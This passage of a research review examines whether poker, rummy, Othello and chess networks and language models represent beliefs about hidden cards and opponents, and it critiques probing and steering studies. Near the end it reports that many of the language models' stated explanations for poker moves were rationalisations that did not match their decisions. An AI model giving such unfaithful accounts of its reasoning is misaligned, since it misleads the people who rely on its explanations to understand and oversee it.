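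Playing strength is weak evidence that a program has accurate beliefs. Ataraxos with search had a rating of 2218 when it used the learned belief network and 2148 when it used a uniform belief instead, so the better version should score about 60% against the other. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result from Legends of Code and Magic, a card game with about 2¹⁰¹ possible hidden states. Its agent guesses the opponent's deck from a fixed collection built from another program's choices, then searches as though the guess were true. This raised its win rate against the reigning champion program from 26.8% to 51.4%.

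*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents search methods that achieve superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players can't see most of the opponent's pieces. The methods don't need common knowledge, which public belief states require.

### Networks that would have to form their own beliefs

DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, learned by playing against itself, without search and without a belief as input. It did not play as well as the top human players. Its developers reported that it bluffed, but this describes its moves and doesn't show what the network represented when it made them.

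AlphaHoldem is the closest equivalent in poker. According to Murgoci and colleagues, who based AlphaExploitem on it, one part of its network processes the cards and another processes the betting. AlphaHoldem trains against a pool of its strongest past versions. It is not given a range, and its results don't show whether it estimates what Ben holds or has only learned profitable patterns of play.

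Very little published work has looked inside networks like these. At the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, a demonstration called *Play Imperfect Information Games against Neural Networks* let visitors play poker and similar games against trained networks. A display showed the network's internal activity, its best prediction of the visitor's cards and the predicted probability that the visitor was bluffing. The published description doesn't report how accurate these predictions were or how the display obtained them.

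Začiragić's work on bluffing is more detailed, but it concerns behaviour. It compares CFR with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the payoff of each action and usually picks the highest, in Leduc hold'em. In this game, each player has one private card, a single shared card appears after the first round of betting, and a pair beats any other hand. In the thesis, which used the normal deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings, the DQN bluffed far more than CFR. In a follow-up with a 52-card deck, *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025), CFR bluffed more than the DQN. The opponent folded to between 34% and 39% of bluffs, whichever program made them.

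The larger deck and longer training could explain the reversal, but the thesis may also contain a mistake. It counts about 44,000 bluffs by the DQN but only about 19,000 responses to them by CFR. It also counts more than 40,000 responses by the DQN to CFR's bluffs, which were supposedly rarer. These figures would make more sense if the two programs' names were swapped in one set of charts.

The thesis's definition of a bluff is another problem, because it includes every raise with an unpaired jack or queen. Before the shared card appears, a queen is an average hand, with two jacks below it and two kings above, so raising with one need not be a bluff. Raises with queens make up more than half of the DQN's counted bluffs. Začiragić and colleagues added a stricter definition, under which the hand must be weaker than the opponent would expect after that action, and the action must earn more than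 checking or calling. They could not calculate the opponent's full belief, so they compared each hand with the average strength of hands played with the same action. They suggest that CFR bluffs to remain unpredictable and the DQN bluffs when it predicts a profit. This follows from how the algorithms work, but they did not test it on the DQN's activations.

In *IRumAI*, Mohan (2026) probed a network for hidden cards. IRumAI plays two-player Indian rummy, in which each player holds 13 cards and tries to arrange them into sets and sequences. On each turn, a player takes either the top discard, which the opponent sees, or an unknown card from the deck, and then discards one. After imitating a stronger program, the network trained against two simple ones. It does not use search.

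Mohan recorded 256 activations at every decision in 6,000 games and trained a linear probe to predict which of the 52 cards the opponent held. He put each game's positions entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. He compared the probe with a card-counting rule that gives equal probability to every card not known to be elsewhere.

| Method | AUROC | Share of the opponent's cards among its top 13 guesses |
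|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 24.9% |
| Card counting | 0.710 | 37.3% |
| Linear probe | 0.744 | 47.2% |

Mohan concludes that the network infers the opponent's hand from the history of play, and that the probe identifies cards beyond what public information alone can determine. The second claim can't be literally true, because the network receives only public information and its own hand. The probe beats a card-counting rule that makes weak use of that information. If the opponent picks up the nine of clubs from the discards and keeps it, everyone knows where it is. But the rule, as Mohan describes it, still gives the nine the same probability as any unseen card, about one in three early in the game. The network's input marks every card the opponent has picked up, so the probe's advantage could come from reading those marks.

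A probe trained directly on the input, like the control that Sobotka and colleagues used for language models, would show how much of the advantage remains. Mohan did not report one, and he did not change the activations to see whether IRumAI would discard differently. The result shows that the activations contain information about the opponent's hand, but not whether the network worked any of it out or uses it to choose a card.

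## Does a network trained only on game records form beliefs of its own?

IRumAI learned by playing, and its input already marked every card its opponent had picked up. A network trained only to predict written records of games receives just a string of symbols, such as "Ben bets, Anna calls", without a board, a range or a reward. If a probe finds a board or a belief in that network's activations, either the network learned to represent it during training or the probe computed it from the record.

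### Boards recovered from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random games of Othello, in which placing a disc flips any enemy discs it encloses in a line. The training data contained only the names of the squares played. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It did almost as well when its training games used only three of the four possible opening moves, so it had not simply memorised games.

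A two-layer probe misclassified squares (as black, white or empty) 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It also worked on boards that can't arise in legal play.

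Linear probes did badly in this experiment, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the choice of labels caused the errors. When they replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Adding a probe's direction to the activations was then enough to flip a disc, and cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A researcher looking for a belief in a poker network could also choose the wrong labels, because she doesn't know in advance whether the network represents Ben's hand by its cards, its strength or its chance of beating Anna's.

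The board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. Late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests the network also has some shortcut. The basic finding has held up well, though. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recovered the board layout from seven language models trained on Othello moves.

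Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, turned to chess, using a network trained on 16 million games played by people. Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% in an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the activations to erase a piece that the network was about to move. The share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%.

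Karvonen also probed for players' skill, which the moves suggest but don't determine. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" vector to the network's activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. These skill results are the closest the board-game experiments come to finding an opponent model.

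### What hidden cards add

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly. When cards are hidden, the best prediction has to average over what they might be:

P(next symbol | record) = Σ_z P(next symbol | z, record) × P(z | record)

Here z is the hidden part of the game, such as Ben's card, and P(z | record) is the belief.

Suppose a network learns from Kuhn poker records that always show Anna's card but show Ben's only at the end, if one of them calls a bet. Anna has the jack, Ben checks and Anna bets. If Ben plays the equilibrium with *a* = 0, he is equally likely to have the queen or the king. He calls a third of the time with the queen and always with the king, so the network should predict a call with probability ½ × 1/3 + ½ × 1 = 2/3. If *a* = 1/3, his check means he has the queen, and he calls with it two thirds of the time. The network should again predict 2/3, although the correct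 belief about Ben's card is different. The difference appears only when Ben calls and shows his card, which is the queen every time if *a* = 1/3 but a quarter of the time if *a* = 0.

A probe that recovers a belief may therefore have found only a prediction of the next symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, distinguished beliefs from next-symbol predictions using simple artificial sources of symbols. One source repeats a cycle of a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" can work out that the random digit comes next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has a one-half chance of being 0. But the digit after that is always 0 following "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time following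 "10". A network that treated the two cases alike would make worse predictions one step later.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on two more complicated sources, calculated the correct belief for every sequence, and fitted a linear map from the activations to those beliefs. For a source with three hidden states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted. The map reproduced the fractal, even for sequences left out of the fitting, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among sequences. The other source has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-digit predictions poorly (0.31). For this source, the researchers had to combine the activations from all layers, so a probe on any single layer would have missed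 the belief.

They did not test whether the networks used these beliefs. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of two simple automata that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered the correct belief about each automaton with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one automaton with a belief from another sequence, the network's prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one the new belief implied. The same edit failed for some other pairs of automata.

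The network stored the two beliefs in separate parts of its activations, which saves space. If the automata have m and n hidden states, a joint belief takes mn − 1 numbers and two separate beliefs take m + n − 2. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that separate beliefs lose no information only when the hidden states start out independent. Poker hands come from one deck, so they are never independent. If one opponent has the ace of spades, another can't, so separate beliefs about their hands would be an approximation.

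Similar results hold for much larger networks that never trained on such sources. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six general language models 20,000-symbol prompts from each of 40 artificial sources. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99, and replacing the decoded beliefs changed the models' predictions. They also compared the belief probes with what the next-symbol probabilities alone could explain. As expected, the probes had no advantage for sources where the beliefs and the next-symbol probabilities contain the same information.

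Poker is far bigger than the games in any of these sources. Before any shared cards appear, one opponent might hold any of 1,225 hands, while a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has only 768 activations per symbol at each layer. Such a network can't give every hand its own independent direction, so it would have to compress the range. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give some idea of what it might drop. They trained networks to act in mazes and on hillsides with limited information. During training, the networks' activations came to contain more information about the correct belief for variables that mattered to the task and less for those that didn't. A poker network might likewise keep the probability that Ben has a strong hand but lose the probability of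 each exact hand. A probe for his full range would then fail even though the network had a useful belief.

### A network trained on poker records

Kamel and colleagues applied the Othello method to six-player Texas hold'em. They generated over two million hands with simulated players and trained an 87-million-parameter network with GPT-2's design to fill in blanks in the records. They placed the missing symbols at the end of each record and scored the network only on those.

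In their main tests, a linear probe identified a player's hand rank (a pair, two pair and so on) about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe did so about 98% of the time. A two-layer probe's predictions of equity had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, explaining about a third of the variation. Both types of probe identified a blanked-out action about 80% of the time. Kamel and colleagues conclude that the network learned its own representation of poker's uncertain environment, but these results are weak evidence that it formed a belief about hidden cards.

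Hand rank is not hidden, because it follows from the player's own cards and the shared cards. The hand-rank probes also did best at the earliest layers. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the two-layer probe's error fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh, as we would expect if the network builds its representation of the board in stages. Kamel and colleagues suggest that their network gradually discards information it no longer needs. But the same pattern would appear if the early layers contained the cards in nearly raw form and the probe worked out the rank, since a two-layer probe can learn that two matching cards make a pair. This could also explain why the two-layer probe did so much better than the linear probe on hand rank, although the Othello experiments show that a better choice of labels can close that kind of gap too.

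Equity is closer to a belief, and Kamel and colleagues hid the other players' private cards for that test. But as in Kuhn poker, a probe can predict much of a player's equity from that player's own hand, and they don't say whether their simulations took the opponents' bets into account. Even if the simulations did, equity would not specify an opponent's range, because Anna could have the same chance of winning against an opponent with a middling hand as against one who has either a very strong hand or nothing.

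The training may not have required much inference about hidden cards either. Cards were hidden specially for the equity test, which suggests that the training records showed all six players' cards. If so, the network could usually look up what a bettor held. Even when a private card was blank, the same record might show it later, when the players revealed their hands. The paper argues theoretically that a network needs a belief to predict the next symbol of a poker record, but this argument doesn't directly cover a network that fills in blanks after seeing the rest of the hand.

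Kamel and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and saw triangles, which reminded them of the patterns Shai and colleagues had found. They suggest, as a question for future work, that the corners might represent confident beliefs about hand rank and the interior uncertain ones. However, hand rank is certain once the relevant cards are visible, and three clusters of points usually form a triangle in two dimensions.

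An appendix describes the experiments that would bear most directly on beliefs. The plan was to probe for the log-odds of opponents' hands and then edit the activations along the probes' directions, which should change the predicted actions. The paper reports no results for either step, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probes found, even for hand rank.

The simulated players chose actions using their estimated equity and randomly assigned settings, such as how often they bluffed and how readily they called. They did not adapt to one another, so researchers can learn little from the records about how a network would model skilled opponents. But the correct belief is unusually easy to calculate, because a researcher could run the player program on every possible hand and combination of settings. Kamel and colleagues probed for equity rather than this belief.

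Other work on transformers in card games has mostly trained the belief or opponent model directly. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a network with a separate output trained to predict the opponent. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) trained transformers to track hidden cards in Hanabi and tested them with partners not used in training. Finding a belief in these networks would be unsurprising. The rummy network that Mohan probed had no such training, but he did not report a comparison with an untrained network.

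### Separating the network's belief from the probe's answer

Before probing a network that fills in blanks, researchers can give it a record with Ben's cards missing and compare its output probabilities with the correct belief. If those probabilities don't change correctly in response to his bets, a probe that appears to find an accurate belief probably learned to compute it during the probe's own training. If they do, the researchers can test whether the same belief is present when the network predicts something else, such as Ben's next bet.

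The probe also needs to be run on an untrained copy of the network, because an untrained network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, which a probe can learn to use. In the chess results, probes on untrained networks correctly classified three quarters of the squares and more than two thirds of the skill levels.

The researcher also needs to train a control probe directly on the record, and the control must be as powerful as the probe it checks. Sobotka and colleagues argued that a linear map on the raw information could not recover their targets, so the language model must have transformed that information. This reasoning works for a linear probe, but in the poker experiment a linear control would not rule out that a two-layer probe had calculated the hand ranks itself. The input may also contain more than it seems to. According to *Field-Time Transformers* (2026), the usual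 input for Hanabi already lists which colours and ranks each of the player's own cards could still be.

The best target for the probe would depend only on the opponent's bets. A researcher could collect hands in which Anna's cards and the shared cards are the same and only Ben's betting differs, then probe for the log-odds that Ben has a strong hand. The probe could not use Anna's cards to tell these hands apart. In a game as small as Kuhn poker, though, it could still memorise one belief for a bet and another for a check.

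*MetaOthello* (2026) suggests a way round this by using variants of Othello in which the same moves produce different boards. In the poker equivalent, some players would bluff often and others rarely, and earlier hands in the record would show which kind Ben is. When Anna has the queen in Kuhn poker, Ben's bet should then change the log-odds of a jack by −0.69 if he bluffs half the time and by −1.10 if he bluffs at the equilibrium rate. A linear probe on the raw symbols can only add up a separate contribution from each one, so it can't make the effect of the bet depend on the earlier hands. If a linear probe on the trained network recovers both changes, and the same probe on an untrained network doesn't, the trained network has probably combined the evidence itself.

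The researcher could then test whether the network uses the decoded probability by editing the activations. If it does, raising the probability of a jack from 1/4 to 1/2 should make the network predict that Ben will show a jack half the time when Anna calls.

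## Do language models track the other players, and act on what they track?

A card player can do well while knowing nothing about the opponent's habits. In Kuhn poker, Anna's equilibrium strategy with the queen is to call one bet in three, and Ben can't make her full strategy lose money on average. But the strategy also ignores his weaknesses. If he bets every card, calling with the queen gains her an average of one chip over folding, but she calls only a third of the time. If he never bluffs, every call loses her one more chip than folding would, and she still calls a third of the time.

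With an accurate model of her opponent, Anna would always call the first Ben and always fold to the second. A researcher can therefore test for such a model by changing only the opponent's habits and checking whether the player's activations and actions change. They should change if the player has a model of this opponent, and stay the same if it follows an equilibrium strategy. A change in play alone doesn't show that the player has a model, because a player following a crude rule such as "repeat the last move if it won, otherwise switch" also reacts to the opponent without predicting anything.

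Language models suit this kind of test because a prompt can describe any history of play. Researchers can also compare what a probe finds in a model's activations with what the model answers when asked.

### What the probes found and what the models answered

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. These models have public weights, which are needed to read their activations, but they are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

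The models played three kinds of game. In the repeated matrix games, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the points for each combination. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds listed in the prompt. The other two games are three-player Kuhn poker, with up to three rounds of betting, and The Chameleon, in which four players give one-word clues about a secret word. In both, all the players are copies of the same model.

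The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the last symbol of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also gave the model the same prompt with a question about the hidden fact added at the end. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers for four of the five targets.

| Target | What a player could infer it from | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's probability of playing A | Past moves | Probe |
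| Equilibrium of a matrix game | The table of points | Probe |
| Opponent's card in poker | The betting and the player's own card | Probe |
| Who the chameleon is | The clues | Probe |
| The secret word | The clues and the list of possible words | Model's answer |

The exception is The Chameleon, where the method for reading activations did worse because it was not trained on correct answers. Each category in the game has its own 16 possible words, so the researchers could not train an ordinary probe with a fixed set of outputs. Instead, they measured how closely the activations matched the model's internal representation of each word.

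The other four probes did have that training, but the models answered without it. In the matrix games, for example, the researchers drew the opponent's probability of playing A uniformly from 0 to 1, so after one round in which the opponent plays A, the best estimate of that probability is 2/3. A probe can learn this from thousands of examples, but the researchers never told the model how they chose its opponents. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from what they learned about the experiment.

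The control probe trained on the prompt's game information predicted the opponent's probability of playing A almost as well as the activation probe did. That probability is the target closest to an opponent model, but it is little more than a count of past moves, so the activation probe's success is weak evidence that the model inferred anything. The control probe stayed near chance for the equilibrium, so the model must have done some of that calculation. However, the equilibrium follows from the table of points and has nothing to do with this opponent's habits.

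A harder version of the task gives better evidence. The prompt says that the opponent is one of two types, and the model has to work out which. In the simplest condition, the prompt states how often each type plays A. In the second condition, each type behaves differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, so the model has to keep two counts. In the third condition, the prompt gives only a table of points for each type, and the model has to find each table's equilibrium and compare it with the opponent's moves.

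Probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time for the larger models in the simplest condition. Accuracy fell below 65% in the second condition and was sometimes close to chance in the third. Even perfect reasoning would sometimes get the type wrong. In one sample prompt, one type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%, so someone who saw the opponent's eight moves and used Bayes' rule would identify the type correctly about 85% of the time.

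The models' actions followed a different pattern. They chose the best response to the opponent's true type less often in the second condition than in the first. The larger models chose it most often in the third, where the probes did worst. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the table of points, without first working out the type. If so, a probe's failure to decode the type would correctly reflect that the model didn't use it.

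### Belief updates over a long game

A good opponent model should also respond correctly to each new move. Sobotka and colleagues measured this with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC), which earlier researchers had applied to language models' output probabilities. It compares two changes in log-odds. The first is the term that Bayes' rule adds after the opponent's action aₜ, as it did after each of Ben's bets:

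Λₜ = ln [π₁(aₜ) / π₂(aₜ)]

Here π₁(aₜ) and π₂(aₜ) are the probabilities that an opponent of type 1 or type 2 would take action aₜ. For the types in the sample prompt, the term is −0.81 after the opponent plays A and +0.67 after the opponent plays B.

The second is the change that the probe or the model's answer shows:

Δₜ = ln [bₜ(1) / bₜ(2)] − ln [bₜ₋₁(1) / bₜ₋₁(2)]

where bₜ(1) is the probability given to type 1 after round t. The coefficient for that round is the correlation between the two changes across all the games:

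BCCₜ = corr(Δₜ, Λₜ)

A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose updates were always half the right size would still score 1. The researchers therefore also fitted a line to the changes. Its slope is 1 when the updates are the right size.

In early rounds, the decoded beliefs had a much higher BCC than the models' answers, and Llama's slope in the matrix games was close to 1. The decoded beliefs' BCC then fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's slope also fell below 1, which means its decoded beliefs changed too little in response to later evidence.

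Part of the decline could come from the probe. Each observed change is the difference between two readings, so errors in either one add noise. If the probe becomes less reliable as the prompt gets longer, the BCC will fall even if the model keeps updating correctly. But the BCC for the models' own answers also fell, so probe error probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Another experiment points to a possible cause. In round 15 of the matrix games, probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activations more easily than the moves in the middle. Every move is equally informative about an opponent with a fixed probability of playing A, so a model that relied mostly on the first and latest moves would misjudge an opponent who behaved differently in between. However, how easily a move can be decoded is only indirect evidence of how much weight the model gives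 it.

### Whether the decoded beliefs guide play

To test whether the models use these beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations as a steering vector. In poker, this pushed the model towards believing that the opponent had a higher card. They then counted how often steering moved the model's action probabilities closer to those it gave in a hand where the opponent really had such a card. An irrelevant edit would move them closer about half the time.

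Steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the matrix games. The success rate was near 50% both for gpt-oss in poker and in The Chameleon, but the steering vector in The Chameleon came from the untrained method that had done badly at finding the secret word.

The poker comparison is stricter than it sounds because an opponent who really has a high card also bets accordingly, so the two prompts differ in their visible betting. Even a perfect edit to the model's belief about the card might not reproduce its play in the other hand. The 70% result in the matrix games, however, is reasonable evidence that the probe's direction has some effect on the choice of action.

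The researchers also measured how many points the models lose by not acting on the decoded beliefs. In the matrix games, they calculated the best response to the opponent strategy that the probe decoded, and compared its expected points with those from the model's own play. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's own play, which closed only 34.4% of the gap between choosing at random and playing perfectly.

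Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models have a gap between belief and action. The 95% figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it compares a single best action with the model's full set of action probabilities. If the model gives the worse action even a 1% chance, the best response earns slightly more. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison using only the model's most likely action, so the models do play badly, partly because they are biased towards particular action letters.

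But a model can play badly for reasons other than failing to use its beliefs about the opponent. In the sample prompt for the matrix games, action B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The probing experiment draws all payoffs independently at random from the same range, so on average half of its games also have an action that is always better. A model that picks the wrong action in such a game has misread the table or failed to compare the numbers. Only the other half of the games can test whether the model uses what it knows about the opponent.

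The control probe predicts the opponent's strategy from a count of past moves almost as well as the activations do, so a best response to the strategy it predicts should earn nearly as many points. The payoff comparison therefore shows that the models play worse than the information in the prompt allows, but not that they had worked out the opponent's strategy and then failed to use it.

### Is an unused belief still a belief?

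Suppose a probe reads from Anna's network that Ben bluffs half the time, but the network still folds the queen to every bet. Does the network believe that Ben bluffs?

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate information about the hidden variable that a linear probe can decode when the model chooses its action. Under this definition, information can count as a belief even if it doesn't affect the action.

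The triangle of belief, desire and action that Smith and colleagues described suggests a stricter definition, because we attribute beliefs to people to help explain what they do. If the network would fold the queen whatever its activations contained about Ben, then attributing to it a belief about his bluffing doesn't help explain the fold. The activations might contain that information for another reason. A language model learns to predict text, and counting how often "action A" has appeared helps it do that. It could keep this count without connecting it to points or payoffs.

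So a weak steering effect has two plausible explanations. The probe may have found information that the model doesn't use when choosing an action, or the model may have a belief about its opponent but act on it poorly. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the probe as a warning. If the model doesn't use the information, a probe result of "the opponent is weak" doesn't help predict whether the model is about to exploit that opponent. If the model acts on the belief poorly, better training or a longer chain of reasoning could suddenly let it use the same belief effectively.

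Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt. This changed the models' actions a lot but didn't consistently earn them more points. If the only problem had been that the information didn't reach the decision, putting it in the prompt should have helped, so these models apparently also have trouble working out the best action from a given belief.

A stronger model did much better at this step. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, so each player's better choice depends on what the other does. The opponents are programs, some of which form explicit beliefs about what the other player will do next, so the researchers know those beliefs and the probability of each opponent's next move.

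Xie and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recorded games and asked it to report the opponent's belief, predict the opponent's next move and choose a response. It chose the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it used its own estimate of the belief, and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the true belief. In a separate test without the answers, its belief reports had a mean squared error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 for a method that always gave the same probability. GPT-5.4 was poor at estimating the opponent's belief but could choose well when given the correct one, though the researchers point out that a simple rule could also have turned the supplied belief into a good choice.

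Their work also shows why winning more points doesn't establish that a player models its opponent. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves. Against the most sophisticated opponent in its training, its average score over 50 rounds as seeker rose from −13.5 to +2.3. A version trained with a more detailed answer format also played better, but on six recorded games its forecasts had an error of 0.131, while always predicting 50% would have given an error of 0.052. In a game with two actions, a player needs to know only which one the opponent is more likely to choose, so forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same move.

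Kingston and colleagues asked smaller models, of 12 to 14 billion parameters, for their beliefs and their actions in separate calls. The models' actions agreed with their stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance, with the excess ranging from −0.04 to 0.19. The two calls described the opponent differently, so the researchers call the mismatch a behavioural inconsistency and draw no conclusion about internal beliefs. They also looked at 38 cases in which the equilibrium strategy varies its action with the situation. In 10 of them, the language model always took the same action, so it was neither tracking its opponent nor following an equilibrium.

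### Opponent models written in plain words

Language models can also keep notes about the other players, and researchers can read these notes without a probe. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played sessions of up to 100 hands of Texas hold'em. The sessions varied in whether the copies could save notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each of the four combinations.

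Another copy of Claude graded the notes from 0 to 5. A note reached level 2 if it described a player's style, level 3 if it made a conditional prediction, and level 5 if it described what an opponent thought of the note-taker. The highest level reached in each session with memory averaged 3.0 with strategy advice and 2.8 without it. All ten sessions without memory scored 0. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour resembling theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and intend.

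The experiment can't support the claim that memory is necessary. The grades came from the agents' saved notes, but the researchers had told the agents without memory not to create any files, so those agents would have scored 0 however well they understood their opponents. They could still see information about the game in their prompts. Lin and Hou acknowledge the unequal instructions and suggest asking agents to reflect on their opponents without saving the result.

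The same problem affects their finding on deception. They counted a bluff as grounded in an opponent model if the agent bluffed because it predicted that the opponent would fold. This happened in 18.2% of hands with memory and strategy advice, 11.6% with memory alone, and never without memory. Ordinary bluffs occurred in all four conditions, but without notes there was much less chance of finding such a prediction.

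The abstract's claim that the notes emerged "without explicit training or prompting" is also doubtful, because the instructions for agents without strategy advice told them to play poker and track their opponents. The reported levels are inconsistent too. The maximum was exactly 3 in every session with both memory and advice, but the text says individual agents in those sessions often reached level 5.

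Lin and Hou tested whether the notes were true by checking 56 descriptions of opponents against what those opponents did. The descriptions correctly identified the direction in which an opponent differed from other players 55.4% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. More emphatic descriptions tended to go with more unusual opponents (a rank correlation of 0.36). Since all the players were copies of one model, there may have been few lasting differences to find.

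After an agent first wrote down a label for an opponent, its play against that opponent changed about twice as much as play changed at arbitrary points in sessions without memory (0.51 against 0.27 on a combined measure). But one of the statistical tests found no significant change (p = 0.26), and the comparison doesn't show that writing the label caused the change. Losing a big pot, for example, might lead an agent both to change its play and to describe the opponent.

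Among agents given strategy advice, those with memory followed a simple chart of recommended opening plays 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without memory. Lin and Hou interpret the lower rate as deliberate exploitation of particular opponents. But the chart is a cautious rule of thumb, and they note that good three-player strategy involves playing many more hands than it recommends. Agents that depart from it could be exploiting an opponent, playing closer to equilibrium or making mistakes.

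Editing the notes would be a better test. A researcher could change "Ben folds too often" in Anna's notes to "Ben calls too often", leave everything else the same, and see whether she bluffs less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *TriEx*.

Six language models played hold'em against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles, such as one that raises constantly and one that rarely plays a hand. After each hand, every model updated a profile of each opponent, rating traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance from 0 to 1. The model received these profiles before its next decision and had to explain its reasoning before acting.

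After 30 hands, the models ranked the five programs by aggressiveness fairly well. The average rank correlation with the correct order was between 0.73 and 0.83, depending on the model. For risk tolerance, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.92. However, the game software gave the models summaries of each opponent's behaviour, so they did not have to infer all of this from raw play. A model that can see how often each opponent raises can easily rank them by aggressiveness.

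To test whether the profiles affected play, Wang and colleagues changed one number and asked the model to decide again. They replaced a trait value p with

p′ = σ(ln [p / (1 − p)] ± 2.5)

where σ turns log-odds back into a probability. A trait at 0.5 would go up to 0.92 or down to 0.08. Editing aggressiveness in this way changed the action in about 26% of decisions. The researchers conclude that the profiles have a causal effect on play that random variation can't explain.

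Their control results suggest otherwise. They also repeated the decisions without edits, since language models often give different answers to the same prompt. Averaged over the six models and both directions, the action differed from the original 25.3% of the time after an edit and 24.6% of the time after a repeat. Only Llama-4-Maverick showed a gap as large as three percentage points.

Wang and colleagues reply that the edits produced changes in the expected direction, with 89% consistency for aggressiveness. But opposite edits often had the same effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 folded about five percentage points less often whether the researchers made its opponents look more aggressive or less aggressive. Qwen3-32B raised about four points more often in both cases. The high consistency may also come from how they scored it. If unchanged actions count as consistent, and half of the changed actions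 go in the expected direction by chance, a 26% change rate gives 87% consistency.

The profiles were often accurate, but there is little evidence that the models used them. This resembles the result for the decoded beliefs, except that these numbers were in the prompt, so the finding doesn't depend on a probe reading the model correctly. The models also received an estimate of their chance of winning each hand, which may have left them little reason to use the profiles.

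The models' explanations were not a reliable guide to their decisions either. A language model acting as auditor compared 2,427 explanations with the cards, the betting odds and the action. For decisions made before the first shared cards appeared, it classified 31% of the explanations as rationalisations. In later rounds, it classified between 61% and 65% that way. A simpler rule-based check gave lower figures, rising from 15% to 39%. Both checks look for contradictions and gaps, so a plausible explanation could pass even if the model made its choice for another reason.

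### Whether a network's levels of reasoning are real

Lin and Hou's levels of strategic reasoning come from the wording of notes. Other researchers have built such levels into a network's structure, but d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2026) show in *ElementaryNet* why this doesn't make it safer to take the labels at face value.

Researchers have studied GameNet, a network from 2016 that predicts how people play one-off games with simultaneous moves. Its design follows a theory in which level-0 players choose without predicting their opponent, level-1 players respond to the play they expect from level-0 players, and higher levels respond to the levels below. One part of GameNet represents level-0 play, and further layers add the strategic reasoning. GameNet predicted people best when its developers removed the strategic layers. Either people don't reason strategically in these games, or the part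 meant to represent level-0 play had learned to reason strategically.

d'Eon and colleagues prove that the simple part is capable of it. Suppose Ben chooses between left and right, and his highest possible payoff is 9 on the left and 6 on the right. Anna chooses between up and down. Her payoffs are 3 and 5 if he goes left, and 8 and 1 if he goes right. A player who assumes that Ben will chase his highest payoff expects him to go left, and so prefers down, even though her own highest payoff is in the other row.

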